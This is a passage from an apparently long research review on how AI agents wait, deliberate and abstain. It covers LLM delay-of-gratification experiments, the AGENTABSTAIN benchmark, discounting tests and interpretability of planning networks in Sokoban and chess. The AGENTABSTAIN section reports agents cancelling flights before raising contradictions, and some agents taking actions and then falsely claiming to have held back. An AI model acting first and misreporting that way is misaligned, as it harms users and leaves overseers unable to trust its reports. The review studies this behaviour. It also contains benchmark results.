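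In Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505, the hazard (the chance that an agent still waiting would claim) rose again between minutes 14 and 19. A mixture of agents with constant individual hazards can't explain this rise, because its overall hazard can only fall as the hastier agents leave. At least some of these agents must therefore have become more likely to claim as time passed.

Discounting doesn't explain the rise either. As in the waiting table, an agent willing to wait at the start should be even more willing near the end. In one published example, a GPT-4o-mini agent with an adult, neutral persona waited until minute 17 and then ate. With three steps left, taking 1 point instead of waiting for 2 makes sense only if γ is below about 0.79. But at that γ, the 2 points were worth less than 0.02 at the start, so the agent should have eaten at once. Something else must have changed, perhaps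 the growing record of waiting in its prompt.

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, describe 19,200 runs of the same task with one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At the start, 12.5 percent claimed, which was more than half of all claims, and 75.9 percent waited to the end. After the start, the hazard of claiming again averaged about 0.7 percent. Personas had larger effects here, with the odds of claiming 66 times as high for a child persona as for an adult one. The odds for agents that sat alone were 0.78 times those for agents that could see others, an effect that did not appear in the eight models together.

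This is probably not an independent replication, because the smaller data set is likely to be part of the larger one. The same three researchers wrote both papers, and both experiments had 64 conditions and 15 invalid runs. In the smaller experiment, 4,619 agents claimed early, and the larger one includes 4,545 classified rationales from the same Gemini model.

### What the agents wrote

The larger study classified the text that agents wrote just before claiming. Two of the researchers developed seven categories from 100 examples. Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, sorted the rest, and its labels agreed well with a human check of 200 examples. As the wait went on, the agents' stated reasons shifted from craving to cost-benefit calculation and fatigue. In steps 14 to 19, agents gave a cost-benefit argument for 42.4 percent of claims and mentioned fatigue for 19.7 percent.

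A language model doesn't tire of waiting for a simulated minute to pass. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models have most likely learned how people describe giving in. They add that the task gives agents reason to mention a long wait only after they have had one. The agents' cost-benefit arguments are just as hard to take at face value. The benefit of waiting stays the same while the remaining wait gets shorter, yet agents appealed to costs and benefits most often near the end.

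Making agents question themselves did not help them wait. The tool let an agent ask itself up to three questions each minute and did not affect the environment. Agents that had to use it cited cost-benefit reasons slightly more often than agents that did not have to (36.1 percent of claims, compared with 32.6) and impulse slightly less often (35.6 percent, compared with 39.4). But their odds of claiming at each step were 1.10 times as high. For Gemini alone, Manakina and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.42, and 74.1 percent of agents waited to the end when questioning was compulsory, compared with 77.6 percent when it was optional.

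This counts against the simple idea that agents wait because deliberation holds back an impulse, since more deliberation should then have meant more waiting. Both papers suggest that the questions may draw attention to the temptation. But agents in both conditions wrote a thought before acting, and those with a choice could also use the tool. The experiment therefore compares two amounts of written reasoning, with no agent that answers without any. Extra reasoning also had little to improve, because 2 is plainly more than 1.

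The paper claims more broadly that rationales with more reasoning are more often self-contradictory. It measures reasoning by the density of words such as "because", "if" and "but", and counts a rationale as contradictory if it contains statements in favour of both waiting and eating. About 15 of 3,479 rationales (0.43 percent) were contradictory in the quarter with the lowest density, compared with about 65 of 3,445 (1.89 percent) in the quarter with the highest.

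The correlation between reasoning density and contradiction is 0.04. This is statistically significant with 13,780 rationales, but density accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in contradiction. Part of the correlation may come from the measure. An agent that writes "it would be better to wait, but I'll eat now" has used a contrast word and made statements for both waiting and eating, though it has only changed its mind or weighed two sides. Claims late in the episode had denser reasoning and more contradictions, so time could also explain some of the correlation. The data include only agents that gave in, so they can't show whether dense reasoning makes an agent more or less likely to wait.

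### Pairs of tasks that separate judgement from caution

In the marshmallow task, an agent that always waits gets a perfect score. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing agents that use software tools on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair and decline or ask for clarification in the other. The two tasks differ in only one element of the instruction, the environment or the tools.

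For example, one instruction is to find the boarding-pass email for booking STN-48291 and save the attached ticket. The second version omits the booking code, and the inbox contains several plausible emails. In other pairs, the second version removes a needed tool, introduces a conflict between two records, or asks the agent to permanently delete an entire folder. Some of these cases are information waiting in the sense used here, because the agent could act once the user replied, but the benchmark still counts a request for clarification as abstention.

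An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts passes every first task and fails every second, while one that always refuses does the reverse, so both score 0. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* passes both tasks with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. General caution helps on the second task of each pair but hurts on the first, so to score well an agent has to respond to the difference between the two.

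Liu and colleagues tested 17 models available by May 2026. The table gives each model's paired accuracy and how often it abstained correctly in pairs where it had completed the task that called for action.

| Model | Both tasks right (%) | Abstained correctly when able to do the other task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5 | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4 | 77.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4 | 65.4 |
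| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5 | 47.8 | 59.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46.2 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 59.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 42.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 40.9 |

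On average, models passed 80.6 percent of the tasks that called for action and 59.1 percent of those that called for abstention. Models with similar paired scores can behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5 percent of the action tasks and 65.4 percent of the abstention tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.5 and 79.0 percent. Opus was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting.

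Completing tasks and knowing when to abstain were almost unrelated skills. If success on one task of a pair were independent of success on the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro would get both right in 0.905 × 0.654 = 59.2 percent of pairs. It got both right in 59.5 percent. Within each model, the correlation between passing the two tasks of a pair averaged −0.10. Liu and colleagues conclude that training a model to complete more tasks will not by itself teach it when to abstain.

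The correlation between acting and abstaining scores does not by itself show that a separate component handles abstention. Understanding a particular task well should help a model on both versions, which raises the correlation, but a model with a strong tendency to act on that task will pass the version that calls for action and fail the one that calls for abstention, which lowers it. These effects could cancel out even in a single network without a separate component. There is better evidence that training can affect the two skills separately. Open-weight models did about as well as closed ones at acting (81.2 versus 79.6 percent) but worse at abstaining (53.1 versus 62.4 percent), and the gap remained when Liu and colleagues moved four of the models to different agent software.

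### Acting before checking

About half the pairs involve actions that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest ask only for information. Responses amounted to a refusal almost equally often in the two groups, at 63.0 and 62.0 percent. If agents had a general mechanism for pausing before consequential actions, they might be expected to abstain more often in the first group. The kind of problem mattered more, with average paired accuracy at 67 percent when a necessary tool was missing but 28 percent when pieces of evidence conflicted.

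Agents often went ahead despite having the relevant information. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74 percent of failures to abstain happened after a tool had returned the warning sign. Seven models, when asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, cancelled before they pointed out the contradiction. In 115 runs, or 2.6 percent of the tasks that called for abstention, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. An examiner who read only the final message would have counted these runs as abstentions.

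The abstention scores also understate how often the agent held back. In 17.8 percent of these runs, the agent did not take the critical action, but it didn't decline or explain either. The benchmark counts these runs as failures, which is reasonable for a user who needs to know what happened.

The pairs rule out a uniform reluctance to act, but not a cached response. A model could have learned to object whenever an instruction says "permanently delete", without considering what deletion would do. Conflicting records are harder to handle with a cached response, because the agent has to compare two results, and models did worst on them. But an agent can compare the results correctly without predicting the consequences of acting.

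The scores also depend on judgements about the right response. Language models generated the tasks, and another model, GPT-5.4, which was also being tested, judged the final messages with a hint about the expected behaviour. Three authors rated 94 to 98 percent of a sample of 100 pairs as sound, and three outside reviewers did the same for 92.5 to 95 percent of another 40. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little.

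### Choices that ignore the length of the delay

A more direct measure of patience is to offer a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, varying both the sums and the delay. Under any model of discounting, a longer wait requires a larger premium. With a discount factor of 0.995 a day, for example, waiting 30 days is worthwhile if the later sum is at least 16 percent larger. For a 180-day wait, it has to be about 146 percent larger.

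Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave language models choices such as 11 dollars today or 25 dollars in 7 days. They then fitted the probability of choosing the later sum as

$$P_{\text{later}} = \sigma(b_0 + b_d\,d + b_p\,r)$$

Here *d* is the extra delay, *r* is the premium as a fraction of the smaller sum, and σ turns the total into a probability. Discounting requires $b_d$ to be negative and $b_p$ to be positive, so the premium at which the model is equally likely to choose either sum should rise with the delay.

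In Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reasoned before answering, this premium for waiting fell as the delay grew. Most of the other models, from the Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families, also lacked the expected pattern. Qwen3-8B showed it with and without reasoning, although reasoning changed the size of the premiums. All of these models are small except a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, so larger and newer models may behave differently.

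When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a sure sum or a gamble, it switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure sum, so it did not have a general problem with comparing numbers. The standard way to value a gamble is to multiply the probability by the prize. A delay has no equivalent calculation unless the model has a rate for converting days into dollars, and the prompt did not supply one. This may be why reasoning helped with the gambles but did not produce consistent choices about time.

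A model that often picks the later sum can therefore look patient even if the length of the delay has little effect on its choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) recommends fitting a discount function and then checking that it stays stable across contexts, and the results for Qwen3-4B show why the check is needed. Wording can also affect the choices. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), which shifts such choices by editing activations, gives delays in days where possible because "in a year" brings in ideas about the calendar. Even a perfectly regular discount curve would not reveal the mechanism behind it, since the waiting-table agent produces one from stored values.

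Asking the model to explain its choice doesn't fill this gap. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) gives an example in which a model chose between a shrinking sum in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. It chose the earlier payment at 17 cents but switched to the later one when the earlier payment fell to 16. When asked why, it wrote that this reflected a common human pattern, "often exhibiting hyperbolic discounting". The switch shows only that three more weeks reduced the value of the money by 15 to 20 percent. Exponential discounting fits that equally well, so the model's choices don't support its claim that the discounting was hyperbolic. It had most likely picked up that explanation from descriptions of similar experiments.

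## The Sokoban network that paces before it pushes a box

The most thoroughly studied network trained only on a puzzle game plays Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target square. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network often walks in a small loop before it touches a box. It can't have learned patience from descriptions of patience, because it has only played the game, and a network like this can be small enough for researchers to trace how it chooses a move.

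*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced this recurrent network, called a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). Its memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and the same small filters update every square from its own numbers and those of its neighbours. Most later work uses DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs them for three ticks before each move. It has no model of the game, no built-in search and no component for deciding when to act.

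Guez and colleagues looked for three signs of planning: handling new arrangements in an environment with irreversible moves, learning from little data, and using extra thinking time. When they gave the agent more time at the start of an episode, it solved considerably more levels.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network, with 1.29 million parameters, to find out what happens during that time. They used a model-free method and trained it for about 2 billion steps on levels with four boxes. The network earned 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. The discount factor was 0.97.

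Walking in a loop therefore carries a penalty. Suppose the agent expects a discounted return of 5 if it starts pushing now. A two-step loop incurs a penalty of 0.1 and then a discounted 0.097, and it multiplies the return that follows by 0.97², or about 0.94. The loop is worthwhile only if the return expected afterwards is at least 5.52. In the theory of thought actions, thinking is likewise worthwhile only if it leads to better behaviour.

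### Extra time at the start

In a thinking step, the experimenter shows the network the same picture again and doesn't carry out the move it chose. The board stays still while the network's memory keeps changing. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, gives the percentage of levels that three networks solved with and without six thinking steps. DRC(1,1) has one layer and runs it once per move. The ResNet has no memory, so it can't use thinking steps.

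| Network | Hard levels | Hard, with thinking | Medium levels | Medium, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 42.8 | 49.7 | 76.6 | 81.3 |
| DRC(1,1) | 7.8 | 9.8 | 28.1 | 33.9 |
| ResNet | 26.2 | not possible | 59.4 | not possible |

The extra time doesn't always help. In the 2024 experiments, six thinking steps turned failure into success on 6.9 percent of levels and success into failure on 2.2 percent. The benefit came largely from avoiding greedy pushes. On levels that DRC(3,3) solved only with thinking steps, it otherwise put its first box on a target about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes.

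If the network responded only to the current picture, its response should be no better the seventh time it saw that picture, so these gains rule out the simplest kind of reflex. They don't yet show that the network is planning, because its memory is blank when a level begins and some of the benefit could come from spreading information about the walls and boxes from one part of the board to another.

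The advantage of thinking steps appeared early, within the first 70 million steps of training. On hard levels it grew a little more and then held steady, but on medium levels it slowly declined. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network got better at judging when to think. The decline also resembles the ten-state example, where the agent thought less as its immediate responses improved, until thinking was no longer worthwhile.

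### What the pacing does

Outside these experiments, the network gets no extra time, but it can create some by walking. Taufeeque and colleagues define a cycle as a sequence of steps that begins and ends in the same state. They found 13,702 cycles on medium levels after merging those that overlapped. Most started within the first five steps, when a bad push can do the most damage. Random wandering would be spread more evenly over the episode, but a habit of walking around at the start of every level would produce the same timing.

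To assess the state of the agent's plan, the researchers used a probe that predicts, for each square, the direction in which a box will next leave it. They scored these predictions against the agent's later moves using F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the probe correctly predicts most of the pushes and makes few false predictions. On hard levels, the score was 51 where cycles began and 68 at the same time steps in episodes without a cycle at that point. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them.

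The low starting score suggests that pacing is not a habit that ignores the level, because such a habit would start just as many cycles when the plan was good. The faster improvement is weaker evidence, since a poor plan has more room to improve. The plan was 49 points short of a perfect score where cycles began and 32 points short elsewhere, and in both cases it closed about 2 percent of the gap per step. Pacing steps therefore look like ordinary steps of computation that the agent takes when more is left to work out. Taufeeque and colleagues matched the steps by time but not by difficulty, so cycles may simply be more common on harder levels.

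A more direct test is to force the agent to think before it moves. After six thinking steps at the start, about 75 percent of the early cycles disappeared. The agent still saw the same picture after those steps, so a reflex triggered by the picture would have caused just as many cycles. According to *Pacing outside the box*, the group's informal account of the work, the network finds the solution during the extra time and then carries it out straight away.

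A habit based on counting steps could also explain this drop, because the forced steps would use up the count. The network may have a clock, since the 2025 paper reports that in one part of the memory, activity along the border walls rises steadily during the episode. A clock alone wouldn't explain why the plan is poor where cycles begin, but a more elaborate habit, such as pacing for a few steps on levels that look difficult, would fit both results.

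Taufeeque and colleagues next tested whether the walking itself mattered. When the agent was about to start a cycle of *N* steps, they gave it *N* thinking steps instead. On at least 60 percent of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, the median solution length on the training levels. So in most cases the agent needed the time, not the movement. The movement could have mattered, because the agent in Hanna and Corrado's grid experiment used its ordinary moves as thoughts.

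They also retrained the network with a no-op, which the original agent didn't have. The penalty for a move was still 0.1, but the penalty for a no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the training run. Agents with a smaller no-op penalty used the no-op more, while the total number of steps in cycles, including no-ops, stayed roughly constant. No-ops had replaced moves in cycles, which suggests that training had favoured the delay all along. If the cycles had been navigation errors, a smaller penalty for standing still should have made little difference to them.

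Halving the penalty for each step gives an agent only slightly more reason to wait. An agent that expects a return of 5 loses 0.15 per step to discounting alone, so halving the penalty reduces its full loss per step only from 0.25 to 0.20. The retrained agents also solved between 60 and 70 percent of levels depending on the penalty, and these differences in skill make small changes in total waiting hard to interpret.

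Some cycles have nothing to do with computation. About a quarter of the early cycles still occurred with the six thinking steps. Once a level has become unsolvable, the agent walks in circles until time runs out, so Taufeeque and colleagues' comparison excluded cycles after the agent placed its last box.

### Reading and editing the plan

Part of this evidence depends on the probe, so it matters whether the agent uses the information the probe reads. For each square, the probe receives 192 numbers, 64 from each of the three layers. Its F1 score on hard levels was 86.4, excluding the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. It could predict more than 90 percent of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

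To change the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the memory. If *h* is the list of activations at a square and *p* is the probe's list of weights for "up", the probe's score for "up" is *h* · *p*. They raised this score to a chosen value α with the smallest possible change to *h*:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

If the score is 4 and α is 30, the edit adds just enough of *p* to raise the score to 30. If the score is already above 30, the edit changes nothing. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The edit counted as successful if the agent's next actions changed to match it.

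Some edits failed because the new direction would have trapped the box against a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore added a best-case measure, which tries all three alternative directions and counts a success if any works. The last column shows the success rate expected from three independent tries at the average rate.

| What the probe predicts | Average effect (%) | Best case (%) | Three independent tries (%) |
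|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 49.3 | 82.5 | 87 |
| Direction of the agent | 7.1 | 20.7 | 20 |
| Next box to move | 5.5 | 15.1 | 16 |
| Next target to fill | 4.6 | 13.2 | 13 |

The best-case figures are close to what repeated tries alone would produce, so they add little information beyond the averages. Editing the box plan worked about half the time, still far more often than editing anything else the researchers probed. The agent's plan seems to consist mainly of routes for the boxes.

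The edits changed only one square, and the memory of the surrounding squares still supported the old route. When the experimenters stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it. On one nearly empty level, it followed an edited detour for four steps and then took a shorter route to the target. An agent replaying a stored sequence of moves would have no obvious way to change course like this.

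Bush and colleagues ran similar tests on their own DRC(3,3), trained for 250 million steps. They designed levels with a short and a long route to the goal, where the agent would normally take the short one. To redirect it, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. The agent then walked the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which layer they edited. In levels where the two routes were for pushing a box, the edits worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases.

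Random edits of similar size worked in about 30 percent of cases with the walking routes and 4 to 32 percent with the box routes. The experiment used 200 levels of each type, but these were rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they were less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

The success with the walking routes and the seemingly conflicting 7 percent in the table come from different tests. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route and repeated most of the edit at every step, on levels where the agent had to walk some way before it could push anything. Taufeeque and colleagues edited single squares on hard levels, often while the agent was pushing a box. The 2025 paper notes that the agent's own direction matters only when it isn't pushing, because during a push the plan for the box determines where the agent goes.

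Bush and colleagues also read the plan during thinking steps and found that it predicted the agent's actions steadily better over 15 extra ticks. They then tested versions of the network saved every million steps early in training. The network began to solve more levels with extra time only once a probe could read its plans reliably. This correlation fits the results of their edits to the plan, though it doesn't prove that one caused the other.

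### How the plan grows and shrinks

The 2025 work, published in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traces the plan back to the network's weights. The memory of DRC(3,3) has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, this number reflects a future move. Strong activity at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box to the right when one is on that square. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves and long-term channels cover later ones, so the network can store a plan to push one box right through a square and later push another down through the same square.

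To find out which channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced part of the network's memory with what the network would compute from a single image. Replacing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while replacing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Replacing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent. Edits to the box-movement channels could redirect the agent in 86 percent of cases, slightly more often than the probe's best case.

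When a level begins, some filters use the picture to place short pieces of path at the boxes, the targets and the agent. Others extend each piece into the next square, straight on or round a corner. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until two of them meet to form a complete route. Each application of a filter extends a path by only one square, so a long route takes several rounds, which explains why extra steps help.

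These filters in effect encode where a box would go if the agent pushed it. The paper calls them a transition model, although the network was not trained to predict the next state. The network also uses them to remove bad routes. Where a path runs into a wall, the activity becomes negative, and the filters that extended the path carry this negative activity back along it.

In one test level, the path growing back from the target reached a fork and continued along a branch that hit a wall. Negative activity spread from the wall back to the fork and pruned that branch, while the other branch grew until it joined the path from the box. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the blocked branch remained and the finished plan went through the wall. On 512 other levels, similar edits prevented pruning in 85 percent of cases for long-term channels and 49 percent for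 short-term ones.

If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the short-term channels for those directions inhibit each other until only the stronger remains active. On a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections that cause this inhibition left both routes active. The inhibition emerged after about 19 million steps, less than 1 percent of training. Four networks trained from different random starting points developed path channels and similar filters, and most also had this inhibition.

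### Whether this is search

Bush and colleagues say the agent's planning strongly resembles a bidirectional search that extends several routes in parallel. They base this on examples of its plans as they develop. In some, the agent first forms an obvious but blocked route, then replaces it with a longer one that works.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, though with low confidence. They saw plans change over time but found no sign that the network held several complete plans at once and compared their values. They could read the expected return for the whole board very accurately from the network's activations, but when they looked square by square, they found no separate values for competing plans. The number of thinking steps a level needed was also only weakly related to how much work A\*, a standard search algorithm, did to solve it.

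The filters may explain why this comparison was hard to find. The network compares routes locally, at the squares where they diverge, so it doesn't have to compute a separate value for each complete plan. Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the path activity to a value function, because positive activity spreads from targets, negative activity spreads from walls, and the network selects the stronger branch. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they repeat this conclusion but claim to have identified only "sort of a value function".

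However, the activity doesn't measure a route's reward. The network loses 0.1 points per step, so a shorter route should have a higher value, but the path channels don't represent length. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect first. To test this, the researchers placed two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. Both reached the target, and the network chose the long one because its activity was stronger. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one.

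The network generates partial plans and selects among them, which fits the definition of search used here. It evaluates the plans crudely, mostly by checking whether a route is open and how soon it connects. It seems fair to call this a limited search over routes, as long as that isn't taken to mean that the network compares predicted scores. Either way, the process counts as deliberation because it represents possible future pushes when the agent chooses, and editing it changes what the agent does.

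### A network without memory

The ResNet is a useful control. It has 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as DRC(3,3), but it computes everything afresh from each picture. If it also paced, the pacing couldn't be giving it more time to plan, because nothing it computed at one step would be available at the next.

The 2024 paper seems to contradict itself about whether the ResNet, which has no memory, paces. In the paper's numbering, the plan is Finding 1, improvement with computation is Finding 2 and pacing is Finding 3. The introduction states that "only Finding 3" holds for the ResNet, which would mean that it paces, but Appendix B states that only Finding 1 holds and that the ResNet can't pace. The introduction probably has the wrong number, since it also gives the findings for DRC(1,1) as "Findings 3-3", where the appendix has 1 to 3.

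The results in the appendix support this reading. A probe predicted the ResNet's box movements with an F1 score of 84.5. The prediction improved from layer to layer within a single forward pass, but not from one step of the game to the next. An agent can therefore hold a long plan without pausing to form it. The introduction also describes the ResNet's plan as causal, but the appendix reports only predictions, with no edits to test that claim.

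The 2024 paper also doesn't report how often the ResNet walks in cycles. It argues that pacing is impossible without memory, which is right if pacing means using time to think, but the ResNet could still return to a square it had just left. If it always took its preferred move, it would repeat the loop until time ran out, because without memory it would respond to the same image in the same way. If it chose its moves partly at random, it could leave the loop by chance and go on to solve the level. Counting these loops would show how many cycles to expect when walking can't help the agent think, and that number could be subtracted from the DRC's total.

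DRC(1,1) solves far fewer levels than the ResNet, but it has a memory and paces at the start of levels. Extra thinking steps removed more than 60 percent of its cycles. Pacing therefore doesn't require several ticks per move or great skill at the game, which fits the idea that it depends on memory.

### What would count as a gate

The DRC's memory cells contain parts called gates, which control what the network stores at each square on every tick. Here, "gate" means a mechanism that would determine whether the agent starts pushing or keeps pacing. Removing most of the memory-cell gates doesn't help to find such a mechanism. When Taufeeque and colleagues fixed any one of three types at its average activity, the network solved no levels, so the damage wasn't specific to waiting.

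The 2024 experiments included a probe to detect from the network's activations whether the agent was currently pacing in a cycle. The probe's F1 score was 31.0, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. That baseline implies that the agent was cycling on about 7 percent of the steps tested. The researchers concluded that the network probably doesn't represent whether it is pacing.

This is weak evidence against a gate. The probes' data left out the first five steps of each episode, when most cycles begin. Many of the remaining cycles may have come from levels the agent could no longer solve. The probe also tested for a record of being in a cycle, but a gate might instead represent whether the plan is ready. A better probe would use the opening steps and try to predict, before the agent moves, whether it will pace or head for a box.

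The network may have no separate gate that delays pushes. Its next move comes from its path channels. Routes for the boxes activate channels for the agent's path, and a last group of channels picks out the move at the agent's current square. If no route is complete, the path channels may contain only weak or conflicting pieces of a path. The agent would then follow one piece, turn back when the plan changed, and begin to push once a complete route dominated. Training would favour weights that keep unfinished routes from causing a push, because pushing too early loses levels.

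Taufeeque and colleagues describe a case like this on a level they built, with a single box next to a target and two equally good ways to reach it. The agent walked three steps to the right, returned to its starting point, and then went left. When they edited its memory on the first step to favour one route, it took that route without turning back. Here a change of plan was enough to produce a loop.

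That level had no difficult problem to solve, so the example shows only that an unsettled plan can cause pacing, not that it causes most pacing. The no-op agents also fit this account. If the appeal of standing still stayed fairly constant while that of each move grew with the plan, the agent would wait until a move became more appealing. It would be comparing five actions, much as the waiting-table agent compared two, without a separate signal to stop.

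A built-in controller is the easiest of the four explanations to exclude, because the designers didn't include one. Cached waiting fits poorly with the evidence that the plan grows during the delay and that editing it changes the agent's behaviour, although a habit could still set the length of some pauses. A learned plan without a gate explains most of the results with the fewest assumptions. A gate could still have developed during training, perhaps among the 21 channels left uninterpreted in the 2025 paper.

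The path channels would let an experimenter copy a finished plan into the agent's memory at the first step and see whether it starts pushing at once. If it does, the state of the plan is enough to end the pacing. If it still paces, something else must be delaying the push, such as a clock or a gate. A second test would look for a change elsewhere in the memory that makes the agent push before its plan is complete, without altering the plan. Neither paper by Taufeeque and colleagues reports these tests. Even a positive result in the second test would establish a gate for only one game. The network would have to learn several tasks to show whether the same component governs waiting in all of them.

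## Networks that look ahead without pausing

The ResNet in the Sokoban experiments seemed to hold a long plan without pausing, but nobody edited the plan to see whether the moves depended on it. Researchers have run that test on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. Without the search program, the network processes a position once and gives every legal move a probability. It does the same amount of computation for every position, so it can't take longer over a hard one.

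In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network works out future moves within a single forward pass. On its own, the network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. That strength could come from look-ahead or from a huge stock of patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

### Three tests for future moves

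The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would store a future move at the square where the piece would land. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that had a single winning first move and that Leela solved but a weaker version of it could not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves.

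They began with activation patching. For each puzzle, they changed one detail of the board, such as a single piece, in a way that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced its activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. Replacing the activations at the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, which should matter anyway, the most sensitive of the other squares had an average reduction of 0.55, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

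In the example, what the network stores at h4 influences whether it plays the knight to g6. But h4 could matter just because it is a weak spot near the black king. Jenner and colleagues therefore examined the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position to another. A head called L12H12 often carried information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Each head has 4,096 connections between squares (64 × 64). Cutting only the connection between those two landing squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together.

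Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square, except to the rook's current square. The network could then use information about the move but not about what the rook would do afterwards. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, this kind of cut lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. Cutting the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is good evidence against the weak-spot explanation, because the network depends on heads that trace a rook's moves from a square no rook has reached yet.

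Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square, *t*₃, from the first move's, *t*₁. It scores each square *y* by comparing the activations at the two squares:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{T} U^{T} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here, $h_y$ is the list of activations at square *y*, *U*, *V* and *c* are learned, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights. The test was favourable to the probe, since Leela had solved every puzzle and each had one clearly best continuation.

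Together, these results show deliberation in the sense used here, since disturbing the network's representation of a future move changes the move it chooses now. But Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. Their selection of puzzles also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, in 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent before selection. The effects were weaker in the remaining selected puzzles.

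### How far ahead, and along how many lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles by which of their moves land on the same square. In three-move puzzles, head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the next move went elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. The network therefore does not apply a single look-ahead mechanism equally to every position.

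Its look-ahead also weakens for more distant moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others. A probe could predict the seventh move only slightly better from this network than from a random one. These counts include the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's fourth.

Cruz tested whether the network compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which it was roughly undecided between two good first moves. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that the network weighs at least two continuations, which is closer to search than what the earlier results showed.

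Cruz concedes that the network may be doing sophisticated pattern matching rather than true planning. L12H12, for example, responds to a particular arrangement of landing squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or three to five. But the two descriptions may be compatible, because a learned rule that uses the network's representations of future moves still counts as deliberation in the sense used here, even if it works in only some kinds of position.

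### Solutions that disappear before the output

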